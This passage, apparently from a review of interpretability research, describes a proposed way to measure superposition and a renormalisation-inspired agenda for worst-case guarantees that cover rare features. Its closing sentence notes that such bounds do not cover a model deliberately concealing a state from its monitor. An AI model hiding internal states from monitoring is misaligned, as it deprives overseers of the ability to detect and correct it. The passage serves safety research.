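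Shi and colleagues propose a more direct measurement. Researchers would fix a list of features, a layer, a type of decoder and an acceptable error, then count how many listed features the decoder recovers per dimension. A result above 1 would establish superposition for those features. They found no such measurement for any trained network they surveyed. Making one requires a network whose features researchers know independently of the decoder.

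### Seeking worst-case guarantees

In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) want guarantees that do not depend on finding every feature. They borrow from renormalisation, a physics framework for replacing a detailed description of a system with a coarser one. Each step averages out fine detail and adjusts the remaining quantities so that the coarse description still predicts the same large-scale behaviour. Quantities that grow over repeated steps are called relevant, and those that shrink are called irrelevant.

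Applied to a neural network, such a method would set an upper limit on how much the discarded detail could change the behaviour of interest. An operator could then ignore features below a certain scale without listing them. Greenspan and colleagues offer a research agenda. They have not yet derived such a limit for a language model or settled which measure of scale suits a network.

That choice is critical for rare dangers. A feature active on one token in a billion has almost no effect on average behaviour, so a method that ranks details by average effect would discard it along with harmless noise. A useful guarantee would have to limit the effect of discarding details on every input, including those where the rare feature is active. Even then, recovery bounds like those discussed here do not cover a model that deliberately conceals a state from its monitor.
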